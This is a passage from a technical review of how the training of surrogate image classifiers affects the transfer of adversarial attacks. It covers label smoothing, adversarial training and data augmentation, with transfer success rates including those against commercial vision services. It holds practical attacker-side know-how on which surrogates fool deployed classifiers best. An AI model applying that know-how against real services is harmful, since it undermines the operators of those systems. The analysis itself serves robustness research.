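Networks trained with different losses had very similar activations through most of their depth. Consistent differences appeared only from about the thirteenth of the sixteen residual blocks onwards. The networks also had similar accuracy, between 77.0% and 77.9%.

The last layers differed mainly in how tightly they grouped images of the same class. Kornblith and colleagues measured this by

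$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between the activations of two images from the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs. A score of 1 would mean that all images of a class produce activations in the same direction. Just before the output, the score was 0.349 for cross-entropy, 0.420 for label smoothing, 0.427 for the sigmoid loss and 0.845 for squared error.

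It would be easy to conclude that the training loss hardly affects transfer, since most of the network barely changes. But the gradient an attacker uses passes through every layer. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations two-thirds of the way through, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L = J_h(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_h L$$

where $J_h$ is the Jacobian of the early layers. The factor $\nabla_h L$ depends on the later layers and determines which early features the attack tries to change. Two networks with identical early layers could therefore have quite different input gradients, if one relied on the shape of an animal's ears and the other on the texture of its fur.

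The networks trained with the nine losses were also all trained on the same labelled photographs. Swapping one classification loss for another is a smaller change than switching to a different kind of task, as Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk did in their comparison.

### Label smoothing

Ordinary cross-entropy uses a hard label, which gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing moves a small share $p$ of the probability to the wrong classes. In the version that Zhang and colleagues used, with $m$ classes and with $q_k$ for the probability that the network gives class $k$, the loss is

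$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-p)\log q_y - \frac{p}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq y}\log q_k$$

With ten classes and $p = 0.1$, the label for a photograph of a cat is 0.9 for "cat" and about 0.011 for each of the other nine classes. The more usual formula, which Kornblith and colleagues used, spreads $p$ over all ten classes, including the correct one, so the label is 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the others.

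With hard labels, raising the probability of the correct class always lowers the loss. If the correct class is "cat", raising its probability from 0.9 to 0.999 lowers the loss from 0.105 to 0.001. With smoothed labels, the loss is lowest, at 0.545, when the network gives "cat" exactly 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other classes. The loss rises to 0.911 if the network gives "cat" 0.999.

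Training therefore pulls the gap between the correct logit and each of the others towards a fixed value:

$$z_y - z_k = \log\frac{(1-p)(m-1)}{p}$$

With label smoothing over ten classes, the loss is lowest when the correct class's logit exceeds the others by about 4.4 at smoothing strength $p = 0.1$ and 2.2 at $p = 0.5$. With hard labels, a larger gap always lowers the loss. Smaller gaps tend to go with smaller gradients. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger smoothing steadily made networks smoother with respect to their input on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette.

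These surrogates were much worse, although their smoothness should have made them better. The table gives transfer success rates under PGD and each surrogate's accuracy on clean images.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, untargeted, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, targeted, 8/255 | ImageNette, VGG16, untargeted, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
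| Hard labels | 79.9% | 39.4% | 28.7% | 94.4% | 96.7% |
| Smoothed, $p=0.1$ | 47.5% | 9.9% | 13.2% | 94.8% | 97.5% |
| Smoothed, $p=0.5$ | 50.7% | 13.5% | 9.1% | 94.4% | 98.0% |

Even mild label smoothing lowered the attack success rate by 32 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and halved it on ImageNette. The smoothed networks were about as accurate as the others on CIFAR-10 and more accurate on ImageNette, so poor accuracy cannot explain the drop. Smoothing also lowered the success rate against two commercial services, from 30.0% to 23.4% for Baidu and from 18.6% to 12.2% for Alibaba, while the rate for Amazon stayed at about 9.5%.

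### Why label-smoothed surrogates do badly

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in transfer to lost gradient similarity. Label smoothing reduced the gradient similarity between a ResNet-18 surrogate and a standard VGG16 target from 0.141 to 0.047. They argue that smoothing changes the distribution of the training data by pairing images with partly wrong labels, and that networks trained on different distributions have less similar gradients. Mixup and CutMix, which also change the labels, reduced similarity much more than cutout, which only hides part of the image. In their account, the extra smoothness cannot make up for the lost similarity.

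They also attacked label-smoothed VGG16 targets, which makes it possible to test this account. The next table shows all four combinations. The paper does not give the budget for these attacks, but it was almost certainly 8/255, because success rates for several surrogates closely match those against standard targets at that budget.

| ResNet-18 surrogate | VGG16 target | Gradient similarity | Transfer success rate |
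|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | Hard labels | 0.141 | 71.4% |
| Smoothed | Hard labels | 0.047 | 44.8% |
| Hard labels | Smoothed | 0.014 | 72.3% |
| Smoothed | Smoothed | 0.022 | 46.7% |

Smoothing the surrogate's labels lowered attack success by about 26 points whether or not the target's labels were smoothed, while smoothing the target's labels changed it by only 1 or 2 points. The matching effect, calculated with the formula given earlier for the learning rate, is 46.7 + 71.4 − 44.8 − 72.3 = 1.0 points, well within the noise. Label smoothing therefore affects transfer almost entirely through the surrogate. A developer gains no protection by using it, and an attacker who copies the developer does worse than one who trains the surrogate without it.

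The similarity column is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The gradients of a standard surrogate and a label-smoothed target had a similarity of only 0.014, a tenth of the similarity between a standard surrogate and a standard target, but the attack worked just as well. A surrogate trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty did even better, fooling the label-smoothed target 96.9% of the time with a similarity of 0.024. Low gradient similarity at the clean image evidently doesn't prevent transfer, so it cannot be the whole reason that label-smoothed surrogates fail.

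A plausible alternative is that label smoothing makes the gradient at clean images uninformative. Training holds the logit gaps near a fixed value around ordinary images, so the loss may be nearly flat there and its gradient a poor guide to where the loss rises further out. A perturbation made on another network would carry the image past this flat region, so the region would not protect a label-smoothed target. An attack made on the label-smoothed network would have to start inside the flat region and could move in a poor direction. This would explain the greater smoothness, the low similarities in both directions and the one-sided effect on transfer, but it is a conjecture and would need direct tests.

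Part of the damage that label smoothing does to transfer on CIFAR-10 seems to come from how PGD behaves on a label-smoothed network. The damage was smaller with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, some of which use no gradients. Against ResNet-50 at 8/255, AutoAttack succeeded 62.9% ± 7.9 of the time from standard surrogates and 54.3% ± 9.4 from surrogates with mild smoothing. This gap of about 9 points is within the error bars, compared with a gap of 32 points under PGD. PGD's behaviour doesn't explain the results on ImageNette, where the disadvantage persisted under AutoAttack (27.4% from standard surrogates and 11.1% from smoothed ones, against VGG16).

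### Labels from a teacher network

Label smoothing treats every wrong class alike. In distillation, a developer trains a network on the output probabilities of another, called the teacher, which usually gives some wrong classes more probability than others. If $r_k$ is the teacher's probability for class $k$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{distil}} = -\sum_k r_k \log q_k$$

Researchers sometimes call the information in the teacher's probabilities for wrong classes "dark knowledge". For a photograph of a cat, a teacher might assign a probability of 0.9 to "cat", 0.08 to "dog" and 0.02 to the other eight classes together. These labels limit the student network's confidence about as much as label smoothing does, but they also contain the information that cats look more like dogs than like lorries.

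This matters to an attacker because of how cross-entropy combines the classes. For an untargeted attack, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\neq y} q_k\, \nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$$

The attack pushes the image towards each wrong class with a weight equal to that class's current probability. A network trained on hard labels might give the cat photograph 0.99 for "cat", 0.009 for "dog" and 0.001 for all other classes combined. "Dog" gets 90% of the weight on wrong classes, so the attack starts by making the cat look like a dog, which is probably the easiest mistake to cause in other networks too. If a label-smoothed network matches its labels exactly, "dog" gets only 11%, the same as "lorry". If a distilled network matches the teacher's labels, "dog" gets 80%.

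By this argument, attacks made on a surrogate trained on a teacher's labels should transfer better than those made on one trained on uniformly smoothed labels. If the target learned from the same public teacher, both models would also inherit the same pattern of confusions, which could produce a matching effect that label smoothing lacks.

This argument explains only part of the effect of label smoothing. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong class, so losing the order of the wrong classes should barely matter. But mild smoothing reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 from 39.4% to 9.9%, a larger relative drop than for untargeted attacks. Smoothing must therefore also have changed the gradients of the individual logits.

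### Adversarial training and curvature

Adversarial training leaves the labels alone and changes the images. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as a problem with two nested parts:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_{\text{train}}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

At each training step, the developer runs PGD against the current network to find perturbations that raise the loss, which approximates the inner maximum, and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The training budget $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ limits the size of these perturbations and is separate from the budget of any later attack.

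Adversarial training also makes a network smoother. The loss at the worst nearby point is the clean loss plus whatever the perturbation adds, and a Taylor expansion shows that to second order this addition is at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{train}}\,\|\nabla_x L\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\epsilon_{\text{train}}^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian. Minimising the adversarial loss therefore reduces both the size of the gradient and the curvature. Zhang and colleagues keep only the curvature term, because they assume that each training image sits at a local minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. That is a strong assumption for cross-entropy, which keeps falling as confidence grows. Without it, the first term remains, and it is the input gradient penalty with a strength of $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$.

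Training with a small budget mostly penalises the gradient, and a larger budget penalises curvature relatively more. In the earlier example of a one-weight classifier with a slope of 0.4 and a curvature of 1.44, a budget of 0.05 gives 0.02 for the gradient term and 0.0018 for the curvature term. With a budget of 0.5, the terms are 0.2 and 0.18.

### Small and large training budgets

Adversarial training improves a surrogate when the perturbation budget is small, but makes it worse when the budget is large. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern "little robustness", following earlier work. They varied the training budget from 0.01 to 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.05 to 5 on ImageNette. These budgets limit the length of the whole perturbation, and even the largest is below the length that an attack at 8/255 can reach.

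On ImageNette, one adversarially trained surrogate raised the success rate of untargeted attacks at 8/255 from 28.7% to 52.1% against VGG16 and from 18.3% to 59.3% against MobileNetV2. Gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, with success against ResNet-50 rising from 79.9% to 87.8%. At 4/255 against DenseNet-121, success fell from 70.7% to 65.3%.

The researchers also attacked three commercial services with ImageNette surrogates trained at two different budgets.

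| Surrogate training | Amazon, 8/255 | Amazon, 16/255 | Baidu, 8/255 | Baidu, 16/255 | Alibaba, 8/255 | Alibaba, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.4% | 13.4% | 30.0% | 53.8% | 18.6% | 52.2% |
| Adversarial, budget 1 | 9.6% | 24.0% | 38.2% | 60.4% | 35.0% | 82.6% |
| Adversarial, budget 5 | 7.8% | 16.0% | 22.2% | 53.4% | 15.6% | 60.0% |

The surrogate trained with a budget of 1 was at least as good as the standard one in every column, and often much better. With a training budget of 5, it was worse than the standard surrogate against all three services at an attack size of 8/255, but at 16/255 it was slightly better against Amazon and Alibaba and about equal against Baidu. The best training budget therefore depends on the size of the attack.

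These results disagree with an earlier study of cloud services by Mao and colleagues, which found no strong link between adversarial training of the surrogate and attack success. Both findings could hold if the effects of small and large budgets largely cancelled out in that study.

Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by comparing the surrogate's smoothness with its gradient similarity to standard targets at each training budget. As this budget grew from zero, smoothness increased quickly while similarity declined slowly. At larger budgets, the surrogate was already very smooth, so it gained little more, but similarity kept falling. They also found that smoothness matters more when the attack is larger, which fits the greater benefit of adversarial training at larger attack budgets.

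They again attribute the falling similarity to a shift in the training data. They reason that adversarial examples often lie away from the natural images a network would otherwise learn from, and that a larger budget allows more of them to do so. They did not measure how far the distribution moved, so the link is indirect. The input gradient penalty produced almost the same changes in similarity as mild adversarial training, without altering any training images. Reduced sensitivity to the input therefore seems enough to explain the changes, at least at small budgets.

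### Attacks between adversarially trained networks

Mądry and colleagues provide the most informative results on stronger adversarial training. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with PGD examples at 8/255, a much larger perturbation budget than Zhang and colleagues used on that dataset, and transferred attacks between every pair of training methods. The table shows the four combinations for their wide ResNet under PGD attacks at 8/255. The surrogate and target had the same architecture but different random initialisations.

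| Surrogate training | Target training | Target's clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 95.2% | 0.0% | 95.2 |
| Standard | Adversarial | 87.3% | 86.0% | 1.3 |
| Adversarial | Standard | 95.2% | 79.7% | 15.5 |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 87.3% | 64.2% | 23.1 |

The adversarially trained target lost only 1.3 points to attacks from the standard surrogate, but 23.1 points to attacks from the adversarially trained surrogate. A developer who tested it only with the standard surrogate would wrongly conclude that it was almost immune. Against the standard target, the standard surrogate was by far the more effective of the two. The ranking of the surrogates therefore depends on how the target was trained. A general surrogate effect and a general target effect cannot combine to produce this reversal, so it indicates a large matching effect.

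The pattern also held when the surrogate had a different architecture, a narrower ResNet. The adversarially trained wide target lost 0.9 points to attacks from a standard surrogate and 15.2 points to attacks from an adversarially trained one. An early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues showed a similar asymmetry.

Adversarial training also makes the target harder to attack, but the benefit depends on the surrogate. If the attacker picks the better surrogate for each target, the standard target's accuracy falls to zero, while the adversarially trained target's accuracy is 64.2%. Against an adversarially trained surrogate, however, the adversarially trained target was less accurate than the standard one (64.2% compared with 79.7%), and its lower clean accuracy explains only part of that difference.

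Mądry and colleagues also conclude that networks with more capacity resist transferred attacks better. When attacks were transferred between adversarially trained networks, the wide network was 64.2% accurate and the narrow one 57.7%. But the wide network was also more accurate on clean images, and the attacks reduced accuracy by similar amounts (23.1 percentage points for the wide network and 21.7 for the narrow one). Among adversarially trained networks, the wide network's advantage therefore mostly reflects its better accuracy on clean images.

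The method used to generate adversarial training examples also matters. Two wide networks trained on FGSM examples had 92.2% accuracy against each other's FGSM attacks, but 0.0% against each other's PGD attacks. FGSM produces a narrow range of perturbations, and a network can learn to recognise these without becoming robust to others. Testing transfer only with FGSM would have misleadingly suggested that this kind of training almost eliminates shared weaknesses.

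### How robust networks can be alike and still resist each other's attacks

Three findings about adversarial training seem to conflict. Adversarially trained networks resemble one another more than standard networks do. Their gradients become less similar to those of standard networks as the training budget grows. Attacks transferred between two adversarially trained networks are much weaker than attacks transferred between two standard ones.

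Some of the evidence for the resemblance is the gradient similarity given earlier, 0.178 for a pair with mild adversarial training and 0.141 for a standard pair. More comes from looking inside networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Mądry and colleagues examined two adversarially trained copies with different random starts. Both used only 3 of the 32 filters in their first layer, and each of those filters had a single non-zero weight. With the bias and the ReLU that follows, such a filter computes

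$$\max(0,\; \alpha x - \beta)$$

for one pixel value $x$. It outputs zero for any pixel below a threshold of $\beta/\alpha$, so a small change to a pixel well below that threshold has no effect at all. The two networks also had similar biases for the ten digits in their last layer. Random starts had led them to the same solution, whereas the standard network's filters showed no such structure.

In the first-order formula, the increase in loss depends on the size of the target's gradient as well as on similarity, so transfer can weaken even when similarity rises. Going from 0.141 to 0.178 raises similarity by about a quarter, but if adversarial training also halves the size of the target's gradient, the loss rises by only 63% as much as before. Such a reduction is likely because adversarial training directly penalises the size of the gradient, and a larger training budget should shrink the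 gradient further. Lower curvature in the target also weakens large attacks.

Similarity to standard networks can fall at the same time if networks share more than one kind of weakness. Suppose there are two directions that affect every network on a task. One changes brittle patterns that standard networks rely on, and the other changes robust features that any accurate network needs. A standard network's gradient has a cosine of 0.35 with the brittle direction and 0.14 with the robust one. A strongly adversarially trained network has learned to ignore the brittle patterns, so its cosines are 0 and 0.42. The rest of each gradient is unrelated to any other network's. The gradient similarities are then

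- 0.35² + 0.14² = 0.14 between two standard networks;
- 0.42² = 0.18 between two adversarially trained networks;
- 0.42 × 0.14 = 0.06 between one of each.

Suppose that the adversarially trained network's gradient is 0.4 times as large as the standard one's. Multiplying similarity by the size of the target's gradient gives 0.14 for an attack between two standard networks, 0.07 between two adversarially trained networks, 0.06 from an adversarially trained surrogate to a standard target, and 0.02 from a standard surrogate to an adversarially trained target. The accuracy losses for the wide ResNet in the table have the same ranking. These numbers were invented to match the pattern, so they show only that the three findings are compatible, not that networks have two such directions.

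In one measurement on MNIST, however, Mądry and colleagues found that gradients were less correlated between two networks trained on FGSM examples than between two standard networks. The FGSM-trained networks saw single-step examples with very large perturbations (up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1), so they may have learned to resist FGSM in different ways rather than becoming robust. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of training left networks with no resistance to each other's PGD attacks, so their gradients at clean images would have been a poor guide to their shared weaknesses.

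## Data augmentation and pre-processing

Data augmentation changes the training images at random, usually to improve accuracy on new images, whereas adversarial training changes them in whatever way most raises the loss. Training with mixup or CutMix, two popular forms of augmentation, makes a network a much worse surrogate. If the target was trained with one of them, an attacker who trains the surrogate with the same method may regain some of the lost success, but still does worse than one who uses neither.

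### Changes during training, before the network and during the attack

Augmentation happens only during training, so it affects the network through its weights. Pre-processing, such as resizing every image to 224 by 224 pixels, is a fixed step applied before the network in both training and use. A surrogate and a target can use the same augmentation and pre-processing.

Attackers can also transform images while they compute a perturbation, which changes neither network. At each step they make $m$ randomly transformed copies $D_i(x)$ of the current adversarial image and average the surrogate's gradients:

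$$\bar g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(\theta, D_i(x), y)$$

Transforming the image while computing an attack makes the attack depend less on details that matter only to the surrogate. Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, tested 46 such transformations. Simple colour changes, such as converting the image to greyscale, worked well when combined with standard transformations, and adding more transformations mostly helped or made no difference. Their best combination fooled adversarially trained ImageNet targets 91.8% of the time on average, compared with at most 82.5% for earlier attacks.

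Mixing images while training the surrogate makes transfer worse, but mixing them during the attack can improve it. The Admix attack, for example, adds a faint copy of a second image to the input at each step and keeps the original label.

### How mixup, CutMix and Cutout work

Mixup blends two training images, $x_i$ and $x_j$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = b\,x_i + (1-b)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde y = b\,y_i + (1-b)\,y_j$$

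The proportion $b$ is a random number between 0 and 1. CutMix instead pastes a rectangle from one image into the other:

$$\tilde x = M_b \odot x_i + (1-M_b)\odot x_j, \qquad \tilde y = b\,y_i + (1-b)\,y_j$$

Here $M_b$ is a mask that is 1 where the pixel comes from $x_i$ and 0 where it comes from $x_j$, and $\odot$ denotes pixelwise multiplication. Each image's label is weighted by the area the image occupies.

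Suppose $x_i$ is a cat, $x_j$ is a lorry and $b = 0.75$. Mixup produces an image in which every pixel is 0.75 times the cat's pixel plus 0.25 times the lorry's. On a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels, CutMix could replace a 16 by 16 square of the cat image, a quarter of its area, with the square at the same position in the lorry image. Both methods give the label 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for "lorry", so the loss is $-0.75\log q_{\text{cat}} - 0.25\log q_{\text{lorry}}$, which is smallest when the network outputs exactly those probabilities.

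Cutout hides part of the image and leaves the label alone:

$$\tilde x = M \odot x, \qquad \tilde y = y$$

Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with each method at five strengths. For mixup and CutMix, the strength was the probability of mixing a training image, from 10% to 90%. For Cutout, it was the maximum side length of the hidden region, from 8 to 24 pixels on CIFAR-10 and from 80 to 160 pixels on the larger ImageNette images.

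### Augmented networks as surrogates

The table gives untargeted transfer success rates at 8/255 against targets with standard training, for the weakest and strongest version of each method.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, PGD | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50, AutoAttack | ImageNette, VGG16, PGD | Surrogate's clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.9% | 62.9% | 28.7% | 94.4% |
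| Mixup, weakest | 57.1% | 48.5% | 20.7% | 95.0% |
| Mixup, strongest | 31.3% | 33.8% | 11.5% | 96.1% |
| CutMix, weakest | 46.4% | 39.6% | 16.5% | 95.5% |
| CutMix, strongest | 19.5% | 21.9% | 8.9% | 95.9% |
| Cutout, weakest | 78.7% | 62.4% | 28.3% | 95.1% |
| Cutout, strongest | 63.9% | 49.5% | 25.1% | 95.8% |

CutMix reduced the transfer of attacks the most, followed by Mixup. At full strength, CutMix cut the success rate of PGD on CIFAR-10 from 79.9% to 19.5%, and that of targeted attacks on the same network from 39.4% to 2.8%. Weak Cutout made no measurable difference (the 1.2-point gap is well within the error bars), but strong Cutout lowered the success rate by 16 points.

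Unlike label smoothing, CutMix and strong mixup still clearly reduce transfer on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The 14-point gap for weak mixup is less certain because the error bars are about 7 and 8 points.

Every augmented surrogate in the table was more accurate on clean images than the standard one. Zhang and colleagues use this to dispute an earlier proposal that surrogates which generalise better also produce more transferable examples. The networks trained with strong mixup and CutMix had the smallest gap between training and test accuracy but were the worst surrogates.

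They also suspect that strong augmentation, including mixup, is one reason vision transformers make poor surrogates. Their comparison with SAM-trained transformers changed other things too, so it cannot show how much augmentation contributes.

### The distribution-shift hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues explain the drop as they do for label smoothing: networks trained on different data should have less similar gradients. Let $D$ be the distribution of ordinary labelled images and $D'$ the distribution after augmentation. If $D'$ is far enough from $D$, they expect that

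$$\tilde S(F_{D'}, G_D) < \tilde S(F_D, G_D)$$

where $\tilde S$ is the average gradient similarity on ordinary images and the subscripts show which data each network learned from.

On CIFAR-10, mixup, CutMix and Cutout all lowered the surrogates' similarity to standard target models, and stronger augmentation generally lowered it further. On ImageNette, mixup and CutMix again lowered it a lot, but Cutout left it about the same. Zhang and colleagues note that the ImageNette surrogates started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains the same ten classes, and suggest that hiding some pixels is not enough to undo what a network has already learned.

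That explanation is reasonable, but it shows that the hypothesis is hard to refute, because whenever an augmentation fails to lower similarity, one can always say that the shift was too small. "Far enough" has no numerical threshold, and the researchers did not measure the distance between the distributions. They used the strength of each augmentation as a stand-in, which works within one method but can't be used to compare a 10% chance of mixup with a hidden square of 8 pixels.

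Lower similarity is probably only part of the reason transfer gets weaker. On CIFAR-10, all three methods mostly made the surrogates less smooth, which should weaken transfer by itself. Label smoothing made surrogates smoother, so the case for blaming lost similarity is stronger for label smoothing than for mixup and CutMix.

### Changing the labels or changing the pixels

Mixup and CutMix lowered similarity much more than Cutout did, so Zhang and colleagues infer that changing the labels affects the gradient's direction more than changing the images does.

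Mixing a small number of training images reduced transfer more than cutting large holes in them. With the strongest Cutout setting, which could hide up to 24 by 24 of an image's 32 by 32 pixels (56%), the surrogate's attacks still had a 63.9% success rate against ResNet-50. With the weakest CutMix setting, which changed only about one image in ten, the success rate fell to 46.4%.

One plausible reason is that CutMix changes the training label and Cutout does not. A cat image is still labelled "cat" after Cutout hides part of it, so the network learns to give the same answer from less evidence. With CutMix, the network has to estimate how much of the image belongs to each class. An attack raises the loss by changing the evidence for a class, so attacking a network that weighs this evidence differently will produce different perturbations.

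But CutMix differs from Cutout in its pixels as well as its labels, because it fills the hole with part of another image. Label smoothing changes only the labels, and it lowered similarity to a standard VGG16 almost as much as mixup and CutMix did (to 0.047, compared with 0.035 and 0.036). Cutout lowered it only to 0.103. Changing the labels alone can evidently account for most of the drop in similarity. To test whether this holds for CutMix, an experimenter could paste in the same patches but keep the label of the larger image.

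### When the target has the same augmentation

If similarity falls because the surrogate and target were trained on different data, it should recover when the target is trained on the same altered data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training VGG16 targets with each augmentation. The table shows their average gradient similarity with ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10. I calculated the figures for the augmented surrogates by adding the reported changes to the baselines.

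| Surrogate training | Standard target | Cutout target | CutMix target | Mixup target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 0.135 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| Cutout | 0.103 | 0.140 | 0.055 | 0.042 |
| CutMix | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.064 | 0.017 |
| Mixup | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.160 |

A network trained with mixup and a standard network have a similarity of less than 0.04 in either direction, but two mixup networks reach 0.160, which is higher than the similarity between two standard networks. Similarity also rises with cutout, from 0.103 when only one network uses it to 0.140 when both do.

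Gradient similarity hardly recovers when both networks are trained with CutMix. It is 0.064, less than half the similarity between two standard networks. Both networks learned from the same kind of data, so a mismatch in training data can't explain the low similarity, and CutMix must also make gradients less alike in general.

CutMix networks still show some matching. In the earlier example of a direction common to all networks, the similarity of two networks was the product of their cosines with that direction. If CutMix only lowered each network's cosine with that direction, two CutMix networks would have a similarity of about 0.036 × 0.056 / 0.141 = 0.014. The measured value is more than four times as high. For mixup, the same calculation gives about 0.01, while the measured value is 0.160.

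Mixup may align networks so well because it specifies how the output should change along the line between two images. Two networks that follow this rule should respond similarly to small changes in an image. CutMix replaces whole patches, so it constrains the response to small changes much less. This explanation is a guess, and the results do not depend on it.

Success rates follow a different pattern from similarity. The next table gives untargeted success rates for ResNet-18 surrogates and VGG16 targets. The budget was almost certainly 8/255, as for label smoothing. The paper doesn't state how strong the augmentation was in the attacks on augmented targets, so the third column shows both the weakest and the strongest.

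| Augmentation | Neither | Surrogate only (weakest, strongest) | Target only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 71.4% | 49.1%, 27.6% | 69.3% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | 71.4% | 37.6%, 15.7% | 79.5% | 54.6% |
| Cutout | 71.4% | 71.9%, 53.1% | 76.3% | 79.1% |

Using mixup for both the surrogate and the target partly restores transfer. Attacks from a mixup surrogate succeed 54.4% of the time against a mixup target, compared with at most 49.1% against a standard target. The same holds for CutMix, by a wider margin. But a standard surrogate still succeeds 69.3% of the time against the mixup target, 15 points more than the mixup surrogate, and it beats the CutMix surrogate by 25 points against the CutMix target. Against a Cutout target, the Cutout surrogate leads the standard one by 3 points, which could be noise.

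The matching effect, calculated as before, depends heavily on the unknown strength:

- for mixup, 7 points if the surrogates had the weakest setting and 29 if they had the strongest;
- for CutMix, 9 and 31 points;
- for Cutout, 2 and 21 points.

All six values are positive, but the smaller ones are not far outside the noise, because the baseline of 71.4% has an error bar of 3.5 points. Targeted attacks give weaker support, since the effect is slightly negative for all three methods at the weakest setting (between −3 and −4 points) and positive at the strongest (2 to 13 points). Repeating the experiment with a known strength would take little effort and remove most of this uncertainty.

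Augmenting the target did little to protect it. A standard surrogate fooled the CutMix target 8 points more often than the standard target, even though its gradients were less similar to the CutMix target's (0.056, against 0.141 for the standard target). When the surrogate and target were both trained with mixup, their gradient similarity was over four times that of the standard surrogate and the mixup target, but the attack succeeded less often. As with label smoothing, gradient similarity at the clean image predicts transfer poorly when one of the networks has learned from altered labels. Mixup surrogates are less smooth, which might explain part of this, because their gradients would then stay aligned with the target's over only a short distance.

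Zhang and colleagues draw a practical conclusion in a second hypothesis. An attacker who doesn't know the target's training data should prefer a surrogate trained on ordinary images, because averaged over many possible targets its gradients will be better aligned:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_t}\left[\tilde S(F_{D'}, G_{D_t}) - \tilde S(F_D, G_{D_t})\right] < 0$$

They support this claim by scoring each surrogate +1 for every type of target where its similarity exceeds the standard surrogate's, and −1 where it falls short. Over six types of target, Cutout scores −2, and mixup and CutMix each score −4. This scoring ignores the size of the differences, so mixup's gain of 0.122 on mixup targets counts the same as a gain of 0.001 would. Averaging the differences takes size into account and leads to the same conclusion, with mean changes in similarity of −0.012 for Cutout, −0.035 for mixup and −0.051 for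 CutMix.

This average depends on which targets are included. If most targets were trained with mixup, mixup surrogates would have an advantage in average similarity, but not necessarily in attack success. Even against the mixup target, a surrogate trained with SAM and the Jacobian penalty succeeded 94.5% of the time, 40 percentage points more than the matched mixup surrogate. Knowing how to regularise a surrogate helps an attacker much more than knowing the target's augmentation.

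### Why an earlier study found no effect

Mao and colleagues found no clear link between augmenting the surrogate's training data and the success of attacks on commercial services. In their regression for the object task, augmentation changed the misclassification rate by +0.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5) and the matching rate by −0.6 points (standard error 0.4). Zhang and colleagues say their results contradict this. With surrogates trained on ImageNette and a perturbation limit of 8/255, mixup lowered the attack success rate from 30.0% to 20.4% against Baidu's service and from 18.6% to 12.4% against Alibaba's. CutMix lowered it to 19.4% for Baidu and 12.4% for Alibaba. The rate against Amazon's service changed little, from 9.4% to 8.6% with mixup and 8.0% with CutMix.

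Noise does not explain the disagreement, because Mao and colleagues' standard error of half a point is hard to reconcile with an average loss of several points. The studies used different methods, most obviously different kinds of augmentation. Mao and colleagues randomly changed colours, rotated and flipped images, and distorted their perspective. They applied each of six transformations with a probability of 0.5, so only one image in 64 would stay unchanged, but the labels never changed. The two studies roughly agree on the one kind of augmentation they share, which changes the pixels and keeps the labels. Cutout is the only method of this kind that Zhang and colleagues used, and its effect on the services was also small: 27.2% against Baidu and 9.6% against Amazon.

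A second difference is that Mao and colleagues retrained only the last layer of their pre-trained object surrogates, so augmentation could not change the earlier layers, which also affect the input gradient.

The more detailed regressions support this explanation. For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the object task, augmentation raised the misclassification rate by 1.4 points. For a pre-trained one, an opposite term of 1.4 points cancelled this increase. In the face task, where the whole pre-trained network was retrained, augmentation raised attack success for the pre-trained ResNet-18 by 2.4 points on female faces and 3.8 on male ones. The tasks differ in other ways, and some of these terms are not statistically significant on their own, so the evidence is only suggestive.

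It is unclear why colour and geometric changes might help. The object surrogates were trained on only about 4,000 images, so augmentation may have mattered more for preventing overfitting than it did on CIFAR-10. The services' developers may also use such changes, in which case part of the gain would come from training the surrogates in a similar way to the services' networks. Nobody outside the companies knows how they train their networks, so these results cannot separate the two explanations.

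Averaging across attacks probably also hides some effects. The regression covers nine attack algorithms, including several that rarely transferred whatever the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues used only PGD, so the surrogate's training could have a larger effect on their results.

### What shared pre-processing should do

Pre-processing affects the attack more directly than augmentation does, because the gradient has to pass back through it. If $P$ is the pre-processing step and the network receives $u = P(x)$, then

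$$\nabla_x L = J_P(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_u L$$

where $J_P$ is the Jacobian of the pre-processing. Two networks with the same $P$ have the same factor in their gradients, which can make them more alike before either has learned anything. How much it matters depends on the step, and some simple calculations give an idea of the size. They are first-order arguments, not measurements of transfer.

**Normalisation** subtracts a constant from each colour channel and divides the result by another, and it should affect transfer least. Since $W(x-\mu)/s + c = (W/s)x + (c - W\mu/s)$, a developer could remove normalisation and adjust the first layer to get the same network, apart from small effects at the padded borders of a convolution. A difference in normalisation can therefore affect transfer only through training, for instance because weight decay acts on $W$ rather than on $W/s$.

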